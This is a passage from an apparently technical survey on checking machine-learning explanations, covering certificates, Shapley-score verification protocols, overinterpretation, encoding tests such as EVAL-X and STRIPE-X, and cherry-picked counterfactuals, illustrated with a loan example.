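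For a ReLU network, the proof also needs the tree of splits. In each final case, the solver has bounded the output using linear inequalities, so it can supply multipliers for that case. The checker confirms that every split covers both possibilities, then does the arithmetic for each case. It doesn't have to choose the splits or find good multipliers, which account for most of the solver's complexity. The checker should use exact fractions, because solvers normally round their numbers, and a rounding error could make a slightly negative bound positive.

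Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, can already produce proofs of this type. FaVeX takes a step towards them by storing the final cases of one search as a starting point for the next, but neither it nor the method of Ignatiev and colleagues produces a proof that a third party can check. Such proofs can be very long, since a search that ends with a million cases gives a proof with a million parts. The theory in the previous section makes it unlikely that a short proof always exists.

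One can also prove once that the explainer itself is correct, instead of checking each answer. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this in 2023 with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to Marques-Silva's 2024 survey, their work covered only monotonic classifiers, and other kinds of model remained for future research.

The proof removes the risk of a bug in the explainer, but the applicant still has to know that the lender used the proved program on the right model. It also covers monotonic models, where outsiders needed the least help because they can check an explanation with a handful of runs. A proof would be much more useful for an explainer of neural networks, which relies on a far more complicated solver.

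### Guarantees of stability

Some "certified explanations" guarantee that an attribution remains stable under slight changes to the input, not that a subset suffices. Stability matters because imperceptible changes to a photograph can greatly change its attribution map while the prediction stays the same.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels for any attribution method. They label each pixel 1 if its score is in the top *K*% and 0 otherwise, and repeat this on 100 copies of the photograph with random noise added. They certify a pixel if they can be confident that it would get the same label on more than 75% of noisy copies, and abstain otherwise.

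The guarantee rests on a theorem about noise. A small change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and so can only slightly reduce the share that gives a particular label. With their noise level, σ = 0.15, a share above 75% stays above half for any change smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. That is a small change. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in one of their photographs, it comes to less than 0.0003 each.

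A third party can check this guarantee only by repeating the computation, because there is no witness that would shorten the work. The verifier has to draw its own noise and run the attribution method on every noisy copy. Checking a single pixel takes just as much computation, since its rank depends on the scores of all the other pixels.

A stable attribution can also be useless. Near the output of one network, two gradient-based methods had very high certification rates because they produced almost the same grid pattern every time. Anani and colleagues put four photographs in a grid and tested whether the certified pixels fell on the right one. Both methods did about as well as chance.

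Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, address nearly the opposite attack, in which someone changes a few words to alter the prediction but keeps the explanation the same so that nobody notices. Their method works for models that classify many random subsets of the words and return the most common answer. A word's score is proportional to how often the subsets containing it produced that answer. If an attacker changes a few words to alter the prediction, the method guarantees that the top-ranked words will include some of the altered ones. It doesn't limit how much the attribution changes, and in this situation the attribution should change.

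The scores are easier to check than the pixel labels. If the provider publishes the subsets and their votes, anyone can recompute every score by counting. The verifier can then rerun a random sample of the votes. If 5% of the votes were false, rerunning 90 would catch at least one false vote with 99% probability, however many votes there were. The verifier should also choose the random subsets.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, the 2026 paper with the reliable and compromised models, argues that explanations, like predictions, should have certificates. Whether an outsider could check one with little computation would depend on its form. Checking a stability guarantee based on noise would require running the attribution method again, while a guarantee that certain features suffice could come with a proof for the outsider to replay.

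## How can a full list of attribution scores be checked?

A SHAP explanation gives every feature a score, so a lender that sends one makes many claims at once. The rejected applicant's scores were 5/6 for the missed payment (A), 1/3 for the missing guarantor (B), 0 for applying online (C) and −1/6 for owning a home (D). The three-run check can't confirm these numbers, because each is an average over many runs.

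### Shapley scores and their sum

To compute Shapley scores, start from the baseline applicant, (0, 0, 0, 0), switch the features to the rejected applicant's values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. C never changes the output, so we can leave it out:

| Order of switching | Change from A | Change from B | Change from D |
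| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D, B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, D, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

In the order A, D, B, for example, the missed payment causes a rejection, the home reverses it because the applicant still has the baseline's guarantor, and losing the guarantor causes another rejection.

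The changes in every row add up to 1, the difference between the two applicants' outputs, so the scores do too. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A verifier can check it with two runs of the model and some addition, but the check is far too weak. The lists (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both sum to 1, though the second attributes the whole rejection to applying online.

A verifier can check one Shapley score by drawing random orders, running the model just before and just after the feature is switched in each, and averaging the changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,240 orders, or 8,480 runs, give the score to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. That precision is enough for most loan applications. But if the scores of a photograph's 89,401 pixels add up to 1, they average about 0.00001 each, and measuring one to within 0.00001 could take 100 billion orders.

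### Treating the scores as predictions

An alternative is to test how well the whole list predicts the model's output. Call a choice of which features to keep and which to reset to the baseline a *mask*. Write *s_i* = 1 if the mask keeps feature *i*, *s_i* = −1 if it resets it, and *v*(*s*) for the model's output on the resulting input. A list of scores *a_i*, with an intercept *a*₀, predicts that output as

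*a*₀ + Σ *a_i s_i*.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the mask keeps each feature. The most accurate list for the rejected applicant then has an intercept of 3/8 and the scores 3/8, 1/8, 0 and −1/8. The table compares it with a list that has the same intercept but half of each score:

| Features kept (ignoring C) | Model's output | Best list's prediction | Halved list's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
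| none | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| D | 0 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B, D | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| A, B, D | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Average squared error | | 0.0625 | 0.105 |

Even the best list is wrong in five of the eight rows, because no sum of separate scores can represent the rule that a guarantor and a home excuse a missed payment only together.

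Karchmer and colleagues verify claims of this kind about training examples. In their setting, the mask selects the training examples, and *v*(*s*) is the output of a network trained on only those examples. Each evaluation of *v* requires a full training run, so the verifier wants as few evaluations as possible.

### Why a limit on the error isn't enough

One check is to estimate a list's error on random masks and accept the list if the error is below a set limit, but this can let wrong scores through. A limit of 0.15 would accept the halved list, just as a loose limit would let the company halve its payments for training data. The company could also slightly raise the scores of contributors it favours without exceeding the limit.

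An error limit of 0.08 would catch the halved list, but it would also fail honest lenders with other models. Suppose a model rejects anyone for whom B equals D. The best list for that model has an intercept of 1/2, four scores of 0 and an error of 0.25, so no honest list could pass.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, describe the same difficulty for classifiers. A classifier that is wrong 15% of the time could be excellent or very poor compared with others of its kind. They point out that a simple limit on error works if everyone knows a perfect answer exists. The lender would meet this condition if it explained the score 2A + B − D instead of the decision based on it. The score is already a sum of separate contributions, so an honest list would have no error.

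In general, the verifier should ask for *near-optimality*, meaning the list's error is at most ε above the lowest error any list could have. With ε = 0.02, the halved list fails because its error is 0.043 above the lowest. Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of check *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct", because its completeness and soundness hold with high probability and up to the tolerance ε.

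The verifier then needs evidence that no other list does much better, preferably without computing the best one. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a witness can provide such evidence for simple cutoff rules. Suppose a lender predicts that applicants with a credit score above some cutoff will repay and the rest will default. The prover claims that 5% of applicants repay despite scores below 500, and another 5% default despite scores above 600. Any cutoff of 500 or more is wrong about the first group, and any lower cutoff is wrong about the second, so every cutoff is wrong about at least 5% of applicants. The verifier can confirm both percentages with a modest sample.

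Such shortcuts don't always exist. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a kind of classifier for which verifying a near-optimal answer takes about as much data as learning one.

### Estimating the best possible error

For attribution scores, the evidence comes from writing *v* as a sum of products of the *s_i*, called its Fourier expansion. For the rejected applicant,

*v*(*s*) = 3/8 + 3/8 *s_A* + 1/8 *s_B* − 1/8 *s_D* + 1/8 *s_A s_B* − 1/8 *s_A s_D* + 1/8 *s_B s_D* + 1/8 *s_A s_B s_D*.

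The best list consists of the intercept and the coefficients of the single features. The other four terms are interactions, which no list of separate scores can reproduce.

On random masks, the product of any two different terms averages to zero, so the average squared error is just a sum of squares. Write *c*₀ for the constant term, *c_i* for the coefficient of feature *i*, and *c_T* for the coefficient of a larger set of features *T*. The error of a list is then

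(*a*₀ − *c*₀)² + Σ (*a_i* − *c_i*)² + Σ *c_T*².

The prover's scores affect only the first two parts. The last part is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products of two or more features, often called the Fourier weight of degree two and above. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that this weight equals the lowest error a list can have. For the rejected applicant, it is 4 × (1/8)² = 0.0625. Halving the scores adds (3/16)² + (1/16)² + (1/16)², or about 0.043, to the error.

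The prediction formula needs an intercept here, although the main text of Karchmer and colleagues' paper omits it. Without an intercept, the best list for the rejected applicant would have an error of 0.203. A test that compared this with 0.0625 would reject an honest lender.

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate the best error without finding the best list. Draw a random mask *s*, then make a second mask *s*′ by copying each choice from *s* with probability ρ and flipping a new coin otherwise. Let *h*(ρ) be the average of *v*(*s*)*v*(*s*′). A product of *k* features contributes its squared coefficient times ρ^*k*, so

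*h*(ρ) = *B*₀ + *B*₁ρ + *B*₂ρ² + …,

where *B_k* is the total of the squared coefficients for products of *k* features. For the rejected applicant, *h*(ρ) = (9 + 11ρ + 3ρ² + ρ³)/64.

At ρ = 1 the two masks are identical, and *h*(1) is the sum of all the squared coefficients. *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the height and slope of *h* at ρ = 0. Subtracting them from *h*(1) leaves the Fourier weight of degree two and above. The method estimates the height and slope by fitting a quadratic to *h* at 0, ρ and 2ρ, for a small ρ of about √ε. With ε = 0.02 and exact values of *h*, it estimates the best error for the rejected applicant as 0.0631, compared with the true value of 0.0625.

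The number of evaluations grows as 1/ε³ but doesn't depend on the number of features *N*. With ordinary regression, the number needed to fit the best list can grow as *N*/ε².

Saunshi and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained 12,000 networks for each of three values of ρ. Each network took about 30 seconds to train. For almost half of the images, the estimated best error was less than a tenth of the average squared output. The estimated fit was worst for images that the networks found hard to classify.

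This leads directly to a protocol in which the prover only has to send its list:

1. The verifier estimates the list's error on random masks, with a number of evaluations that grows as 1/ε².
2. It estimates the best possible error by the method above, which takes a number that grows as 1/ε³.
3. It accepts the list if the two estimates differ by no more than about ε.

Anyone who can evaluate *v* can run this check at any time.

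### Secret spot checks

Karchmer and colleagues' main protocol reduces the verifier's work to the order of 1/ε² by making the prover do most of the evaluations. It takes two messages:

1. The verifier draws the pairs of masks needed to estimate the best error, about 1/ε³ of them, and sends them to the prover. It secretly picks about 1/ε² of these masks for spot checks. It also draws about 1/ε² further masks, which it keeps to itself.
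2. The prover evaluates *v* on every mask it received and sends back the results with its list of scores.

The verifier then repeats the evaluations it picked for spot checks and aborts if any result differs. If they all match, it uses the prover's results to estimate the best possible error. Finally, it evaluates *v* on the masks it kept back, measures the list's error on them, and accepts the list if that error is at most ε/2 above the estimated best.

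Both secrets are necessary. If the prover knew which results the verifier would check, it could answer those honestly and falsify the rest. And if it knew which masks the verifier would use to measure the error, it could fit its scores to those masks. With more features than masks, a list can often match every known result perfectly and be badly wrong elsewhere. (Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier used a similar trick, hiding questions whose answers it already knew among those it sent to the prover.)

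The check is complete, meaning that an honest prover very probably passes it. The prover passes every spot check, and with enough masks the verifier very probably gets both estimates to within ε/4. For the rejected applicant and ε = 0.02, the measured error of the best list is then at most 0.0675. The estimate of the best possible error is at least 0.0575, so the limit is at least 0.0675 and the list passes.

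*Soundness.* The measured error of the halved list is at least 0.100 and the limit is at most 0.0775, so the list is rejected unless the lender sends false results that make the best possible error look much larger than it is. If the lender falsifies many results, the spot checks will very probably catch it. For example, with 125,000 results and 2,500 spot checks, a lender that falsifies 250 results has a 99.4% chance of being caught.

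If the prover falsifies only a few results, it may escape the spot checks but can barely change the estimate. Karchmer and colleagues prove that falsifying about 1/ε results moves each average used in the estimate by about ε², which is less than the sampling error the method already allows for. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the prover, because it can't compute which masks the verifier picked at random.

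The orders 1/ε² and 1/ε³ leave out large constants, though. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a squared error between 0 and 1 to within 0.005, as ε = 0.02 requires, takes about 106,000 evaluations. If each evaluation means training a network for 30 seconds, that is about 37 days of computing, not counting spot checks. With ε = 0.1 it would take about a day and a half, but a list as bad as the lender's halved list would then count as near-optimal.

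Ngo and Kim (2026) point out in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that an interactive proof requires both the prover and the verifier to be online, and that a provider may refuse to repeat a resource-intensive proof for each new verifier. Everyone else then has to trust whoever took part. A court, for instance, couldn't rule out that the verifier had told the lender which masks it would check. Ngo and Kim construct certificates that a learner publishes once and anyone can check against their own data, but these are for learning algorithms, not attributions. The verifier needs much less data than the learner but still has to replay the algorithm.

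### From training examples to input features

Karchmer and colleagues prove their theorem for training examples. They say the method also works for a model's internal components, such as attention heads, where evaluating *v* means running the model with some components set to a constant. They also say their results apply to any linear function of such on-off choices, but they don't discuss input features.

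The extension to input features is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one for a fixed baseline. The proof requires that *v* has a limited range and gives the same result each time, and that the mask keeps or removes each item independently. A deterministic model with a fixed baseline meets all these conditions.

The other replacement rules fit less well. If features were replaced with random values, the two parties would have to agree on the draws or do many runs per mask. If every possible value had to be considered, a single evaluation of *v* could require a solver.

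Some practical details also change:

- The prover sends back one number per mask instead of a trained network. Comparing results is easier too, since training the same network twice on graphics cards can give slightly different weights.
- Checking many predictions at once no longer comes cheap. Karchmer and colleagues show that the verifier's work grows only logarithmically with the number of test inputs, because it can run each retrained network on all of them. A masked loan application gives information about only one applicant.
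- An evaluation takes one run of the model, so recomputing the scores may be easier than checking them.

A verifier can recompute the list by averaging *v*(*s*)*s_i* over random masks, using the same runs to estimate every score. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the error of a list computed from *m* runs is on average at most (*N* + 1)/*m* above that of the best list. Keeping this excess to ε = 0.02 with *N* = 30 features takes 1,550 runs. The check without interaction could take far more, because fitting the curve can multiply sampling errors by up to 28. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.005 could then take over 100 million pairs of masks for each average.

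For a typical loan model, an outsider with access to the model should simply recompute the scores. The lender's model has four features, so 16 runs are enough to calculate the exact scores. For a photograph with 89,401 pixels, recomputing the list would take about 4.5 million runs, so the two-message protocol might save the verifier work.

### Small errors can survive

The guarantee applies to the list's average error over random masks, so individual scores can still be wrong. Suppose the lender changes B's score from 1/8 to 0, which hides the effect of the missing guarantor. This adds only (1/8)² = 0.0156 to the error, so the list counts as near-optimal when ε = 0.02. The verifier may accept or reject it, depending on chance errors in the two estimates.

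A single score can be off by up to √ε, which is 0.14 here. To be sure of catching an error of 0.05 in one score, the verifier would need ε = 0.0025, which multiplies the order-1/ε² work by 64 and the order-1/ε³ work by 512. An applicant who disputes one score would do better to estimate it directly, by averaging *v*(*s*)*s_B* over about 4,240 random masks.

The same weakness matters for data payments. Suppose 50,000 people contribute training examples and outputs lie between −1 and 1. The squared scores then add up to at most 1, so a typical score is no larger than about 0.0045. A company could add 0.01 to the scores of 100 friends and raise the error by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance. The protocol protects contributors against large overall distortions, such as halving every score when the scores explain much of the output, but it does little to protect a single small contributor.

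### Correct Shapley scores can fail

Near-optimality on random masks also isn't the same as being a correct list of Shapley scores. Shapley scores are the best predictions under a different weighting of the masks. With *d* features, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives the weight of a mask that keeps *k* of them as

(*d* − 1) / (C(*d*, *k*) *k* (*d* − *k*)),

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. With four features, each mask that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and each mask that keeps two gets 1/8. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the formula gives infinite weight to the masks that keep everything or nothing. This forces the predictions for those two masks to be exact, and so makes the scores add up to the total change.

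The difference grows with the number of features. With 100 features, about 96% of coin-flip masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, but masks of those sizes get only about 8% of the finite Shapley weight.

Weighting every mask equally gives *Banzhaf values* instead, a result that *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits to Hammer and Holzman. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average change from adding it to each subset of the others, with every subset counting the same. It is twice the feature's score in the best list, since *s_i* goes up by 2 when a mask keeps a feature instead of resetting it:

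| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 5/6 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf values | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 3/4 |

Covert and colleagues note that Banzhaf values can't be used to divide the total among the features, because they don't necessarily add up to it.

A test of near-optimality can therefore reject correct Shapley scores. Predicting each output by adding the Shapley scores of the features kept gives an average squared error of 1/12, which is 0.0208 above the minimum. So a test with ε = 0.02 should reject the list, even though the list that hides the missing guarantor might pass. Adjusting the intercept reduces the excess to 0.005, but passing the test still wouldn't show that these are the Shapley scores.

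The protocol has no obvious version for Shapley weights, because the formula for the best error relies on masks that keep each feature independently. A lender that has promised Shapley scores could instead prove that it calculated them correctly. *ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for Shapley-style payments to data providers, and others have done it for LIME. Such a proof would catch a lender that reported (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), but it wouldn't measure how well the scores predict the model's output.

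## How can an explanation pass the check and still mislead?

A certificate can be true and still mislead its reader about how the model works. The reader tends to assume that the named features make sense as reasons, that the model treats altered inputs like real ones, that the features matter because of their values, and that the prover could not have shown a less convenient explanation instead.

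### Subsets that mean nothing to people

Carter and colleagues say a model *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing relevant. They tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, the networks needed fewer than 5% of an image's pixels to be at least 99% confident. Four people who tried to classify images from 5% of the pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole image. The networks were slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full images.

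On ImageNet's larger photographs, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels to be 90% confident. For a pizza, those pixels traced the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A certificate for any of these subsets would pass the keep-only run.

Is this a fault of the certificate or a true report of a bad model? Carter and colleagues think it is a true report. If a model can rely on nonsensical pixels, a faithful explanation should show them, and a method that prefers sensible-looking pixels may convince people that the model works as intended. They also trained new networks on nothing but the selected pixels:

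| Pixels used for training and testing | Accuracy of one network design |
| --- | --- |
| All | 95.2% |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

The researchers concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns. A model that uses such patterns can do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. They mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in its images. The rulers were there because dermatologists already suspected cancer.

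The certificate correctly shows that the pixels are enough for the classification, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them when it is given the whole photograph. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images where a small patch is enough for the classification but removing it doesn't lower the network's confidence, because other cues remain. It is worrying that a patch of sky is enough for "traffic light", but the network may be using the traffic light too. Running the network with the patch removed helps to tell these cases apart.

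The search method also affects how sensible a subset looks. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sufficient subsets in 15 classifiers, some of them much newer. Their search starts with large blocks and refines them, whereas Carter and colleagues' search for ImageNet deletes pixels in an order suggested by the gradient. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which their kind of subset nearly always fell on or overlapped the object people had outlined. But their subsets for Inception v3 averaged 24% of the image, even though these only had to preserve the top class, not reach 90% confidence. The two teams used different photographs, so the comparison is rough. Still, finding one kind of subset, sensible or nonsensical, doesn't show that the network lacks the other.

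The size of a subset isn't a reliable warning either. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones.

Repeating the keep-only run on the same model won't reveal overinterpretation, because the subset really is sufficient. Running other models reveals more, but the results are harder to interpret. As mentioned earlier, subsets that worked for one CIFAR-10 network mostly failed on its near-twin. Networks of two other designs did about as badly, with accuracies of 29.2% and 27.5%. But sensible subsets also differ between models. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found subsets with 10% of the pixels that kept the class probability at about 75% in two vision transformers. The subsets looked meaningful for both models but differed substantially between them.

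Extra runs are more useful if they change what replaces the missing pixels. If scattered pixels are enough on a grey background but not on several natural ones, the original claim depended heavily on the grey. A person still has to look at the subset to judge whether sky is a good reason to see a traffic light, which no number of runs can determine.

(Carter and colleagues got larger subsets by averaging several networks, and also by randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. For one network, dropping pixels cost about one percentage point of accuracy on normal images and gained five on corrupted ones.)

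### Models that treat altered inputs differently

A film review with its key words deleted doesn't look like an ordinary review. A model can therefore learn to recognise such texts and respond to them differently, without changing its predictions on complete reviews. Hsia and colleagues used this to inflate comprehensiveness, the average drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed. They highlighted the top 10% of words in each review:

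| Source of the highlights | Original comprehensiveness | Inflated comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The model scored 92.4 on complete reviews throughout, and the explanations of those reviews stayed essentially the same, so the higher numbers didn't reflect better explanations. With inflation, random highlights even scored higher than the original LIME highlights.

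There is a limit to this inflation. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is

[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x_−S*)] − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x_S*)] = *f*(*x_S*) − *f*(*x_−S*),

so the confidence on the original text cancels out, and the result can't exceed 1. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, Hsia and colleagues raised this difference for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00. Both altered texts were entirely under the model's control, and neither was a text that a user would normally submit.

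A certificate for an inflated explanation would pass. The verifier would run the model and get the claimed outputs, and the hash would match because the special treatment of altered inputs is part of the model. The certificate covers only those outputs, but the applicant or reviewer wants to know how the model handles real cases, and the altered inputs are useful only as a stand-in for them. Hsia and colleagues mention earlier work that used the same weakness to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

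The lender can't use this trick with its four-feature model, because every altered input describes a possible applicant. If the lender changed the output for (1, 0, 0, 0), it would also change the decision for a real person with a missed payment, a guarantor and no home. The baseline for a larger credit model might have an income and age of zero, and the lender could change the output for that baseline without affecting any real applicant. The verifier should therefore prefer replacement values from real applicants who match the features kept, so that the whole altered form is plausible.

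More re-evaluation would expose the cruder versions. If confidence collapses whichever words the verifier removes, the drop is weak evidence about the highlighted ones. The random control suggested earlier for language models would reveal this. But a model whose confidence drops only when the verifier removes its highlighted words could pass that control too. The verifier would then have to replace those words with others that leave a natural-sounding review.

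A proof of robust sufficiency resists this kind of manipulation because it covers every input with the same values for the named features, including those of real applicants. If one real applicant shares those values but gets a different decision, the subset is not robustly sufficient, however the model treats impossible applicants.

### Explanations that give away the answer

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a hypothetical method for explaining diagnoses. It selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but someone who knows the method can infer the diagnosis from which one it selects. This is *encoding*, in which the choice of features conveys the prediction even if their values don't.

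Explanation methods can learn to encode the answer in their choice of features without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and small selections. The selector can achieve both by classifying the input itself and picking features that signal the class to the predictor.

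Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a reward selects at most one feature. On images of handwritten digits, one such method selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

The same training can leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, heart imaging helps predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can convey the troponin result by selecting either the heart image or the X-ray, without including troponin itself. On three artificial datasets where such a feature always mattered, the jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62%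 of cases. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of classes, and to cases where the same features matter whatever the value of the determining feature.

The single-pixel explanations would probably fail the three-run check, since the verifier runs the original model rather than a predictor that has learned the code. But other encoding explanations can pass. Suppose the lender's method names A, the missed payment, for everyone the model rejects and no one it approves. As noted earlier, each of these certificates passes against the zero baseline. Someone who collected them might conclude that a missed payment always leads to rejection. Yet if the other features are independent fair coin flips, the model approves a quarter of people with a missed payment.

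Puli and colleagues' definition picks out this difference. Let *v* be the set of features named, *a* their values, *y* the prediction, and *E_v* the event that the method names exactly *v*. The method encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, *y* and *E_v* are dependent given *x_v* = *a*. In the lender's case,

P(reject | A = 1) = 0.75, but P(reject | A = 1, the method names A) = 1.

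The choice to name A adds information that the value of A doesn't contain. By this definition, a method that always names the same features can't encode, however unhelpful it is. A method that names only robustly sufficient subsets can't encode either, because the values of those subsets already determine the prediction, so the choice adds no information.

#### EVAL-X and its defeat

Jethani and colleagues proposed a test for encoding called EVAL-X. It trains a separate model on inputs with each feature masked at random with probability one half, so the model can't learn the selector's code. This model then predicts the label from each explanation. On the single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, the same method's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

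Hsia and colleagues defeated this test on film reviews. They took the model's predicted label and highlighted words in the review that usually go with that label, using nothing else about how the model reached its prediction. EVAL-X predicted the label from ten such words with 83.7% accuracy and from a hundred with 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the original model. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these explanations went undetected.

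Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, a property they call weak detection. EVAL-X doesn't achieve strong detection, which would require every non-encoding explanation to score above every encoding one. This matters because people want short explanations, which often can't reach the best possible score.

One example uses three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is heads, the label matches *a* with 90% probability. If *c* is tails, it matches *b* with 90% probability. An explanation that names only *a* when *c* is heads and only *b* when *c* is tails hides that *c* determines which flip the label follows.

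Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(*E_v*; *y* | *x_v* = *a*), averaged over explanations.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label once their values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues use α = 20. For the coin flips, the scores work out as follows, with higher scores better:

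| Features named | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always *c* | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Always *a* | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| *a* or *b*, whichever the label follows | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| *c* together with that one | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation above both of the other single-feature explanations, while STRIPE-X ranks it last. If the two labels are equally common and the estimates are accurate, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69 on STRIPE-X, so a lower score indicates encoding.

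Puli and colleagues also tested pictures with four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. An encoding explanation, which showed the right animal but left out the colour, scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for an explanation that always showed the same patch. On STRIPE-X, the encoding explanation fell to −0.87 and the other stayed at −0.61. Remove-and-retrain did worse than either test, because it gave the encoding explanation the same score as the best one. Even REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues had designed to avoid encoding, left out the colour in every picture when it could show only one patch.

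Language models can also encode. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either confirmed the adjectives or swapped them. The researchers asked the model to predict the sentiment and select every word it had based its selection on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X.

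A verifier can expose an omission like this in a single explanation by running the model again with the named adjective kept and the second sentence changed, to see whether the prediction flips. For the lender's claim about A, the contrastive witness (1, 0, 1, 1) exposes the omission in the same way. Encoding is harder to establish, because it depends on how the choice of features varies across many inputs, and one certificate contains only one choice. STRIPE-X also uses trained models to estimate its probabilities, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those models can distort the scores.

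Encoding also weakens part of the evidence about overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues' search used the original network's prediction to choose pixels. The new networks trained on those pixels may have reached 95% accuracy partly because the choice of pixels revealed that prediction. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to remove-and-retrain. A random choice of pixels can't reveal the prediction, so the 51% accuracy on random pixels is more reliable evidence that a few pixels contain real information about the class.

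### Showing only the convenient explanation

Suppose a lender's model rejects anyone with at least two of three warning signs: a missed payment, a recent move and an age under 25. An applicant with all three has three minimal explanations, because each pair of signs guarantees her rejection. The lender can prove that the missed payment and the recent move are enough to reject her, and that neither is redundant, without mentioning her age. But age appears in the other two explanations, and it decides the outcome for anyone who has exactly one of the other signs.

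Real classifiers often offer this kind of choice. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two minimal sufficient subsets per image when the subsets couldn't overlap, and about five when they could share one patch. (Kelly and colleagues object that this work counts a subset as sufficient if it reaches a confidence threshold, which can be so low that another class comes out on top.)

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study the same problem for contrastive witnesses. By their definition, a provider cherry-picks if it shows an explanation that isn't the best available one under its true ranking rule. In one example, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would get her the loan are:

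| Changes | Number of features changed | Distance from her application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Running the model once confirms either explanation. A lender that had promised to show the explanation with the fewest changes would have to send the first, which reveals that gender matters. But if the lender can choose its rule after seeing the options, it can say that it always shows the nearest change and send the second. Both rules are common and sound reasonable.

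One better alternative is enough to expose cherry-picking, just as one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, but ruling out cherry-picking can mean checking every alternative. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that said it minimised the number of changes but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. For each person, it chose an explanation from ten runs of DiCE. An auditor who looked at the first ten people would have found nothing wrong. Among the first hundred, eight had a better explanation that the provider had withheld.

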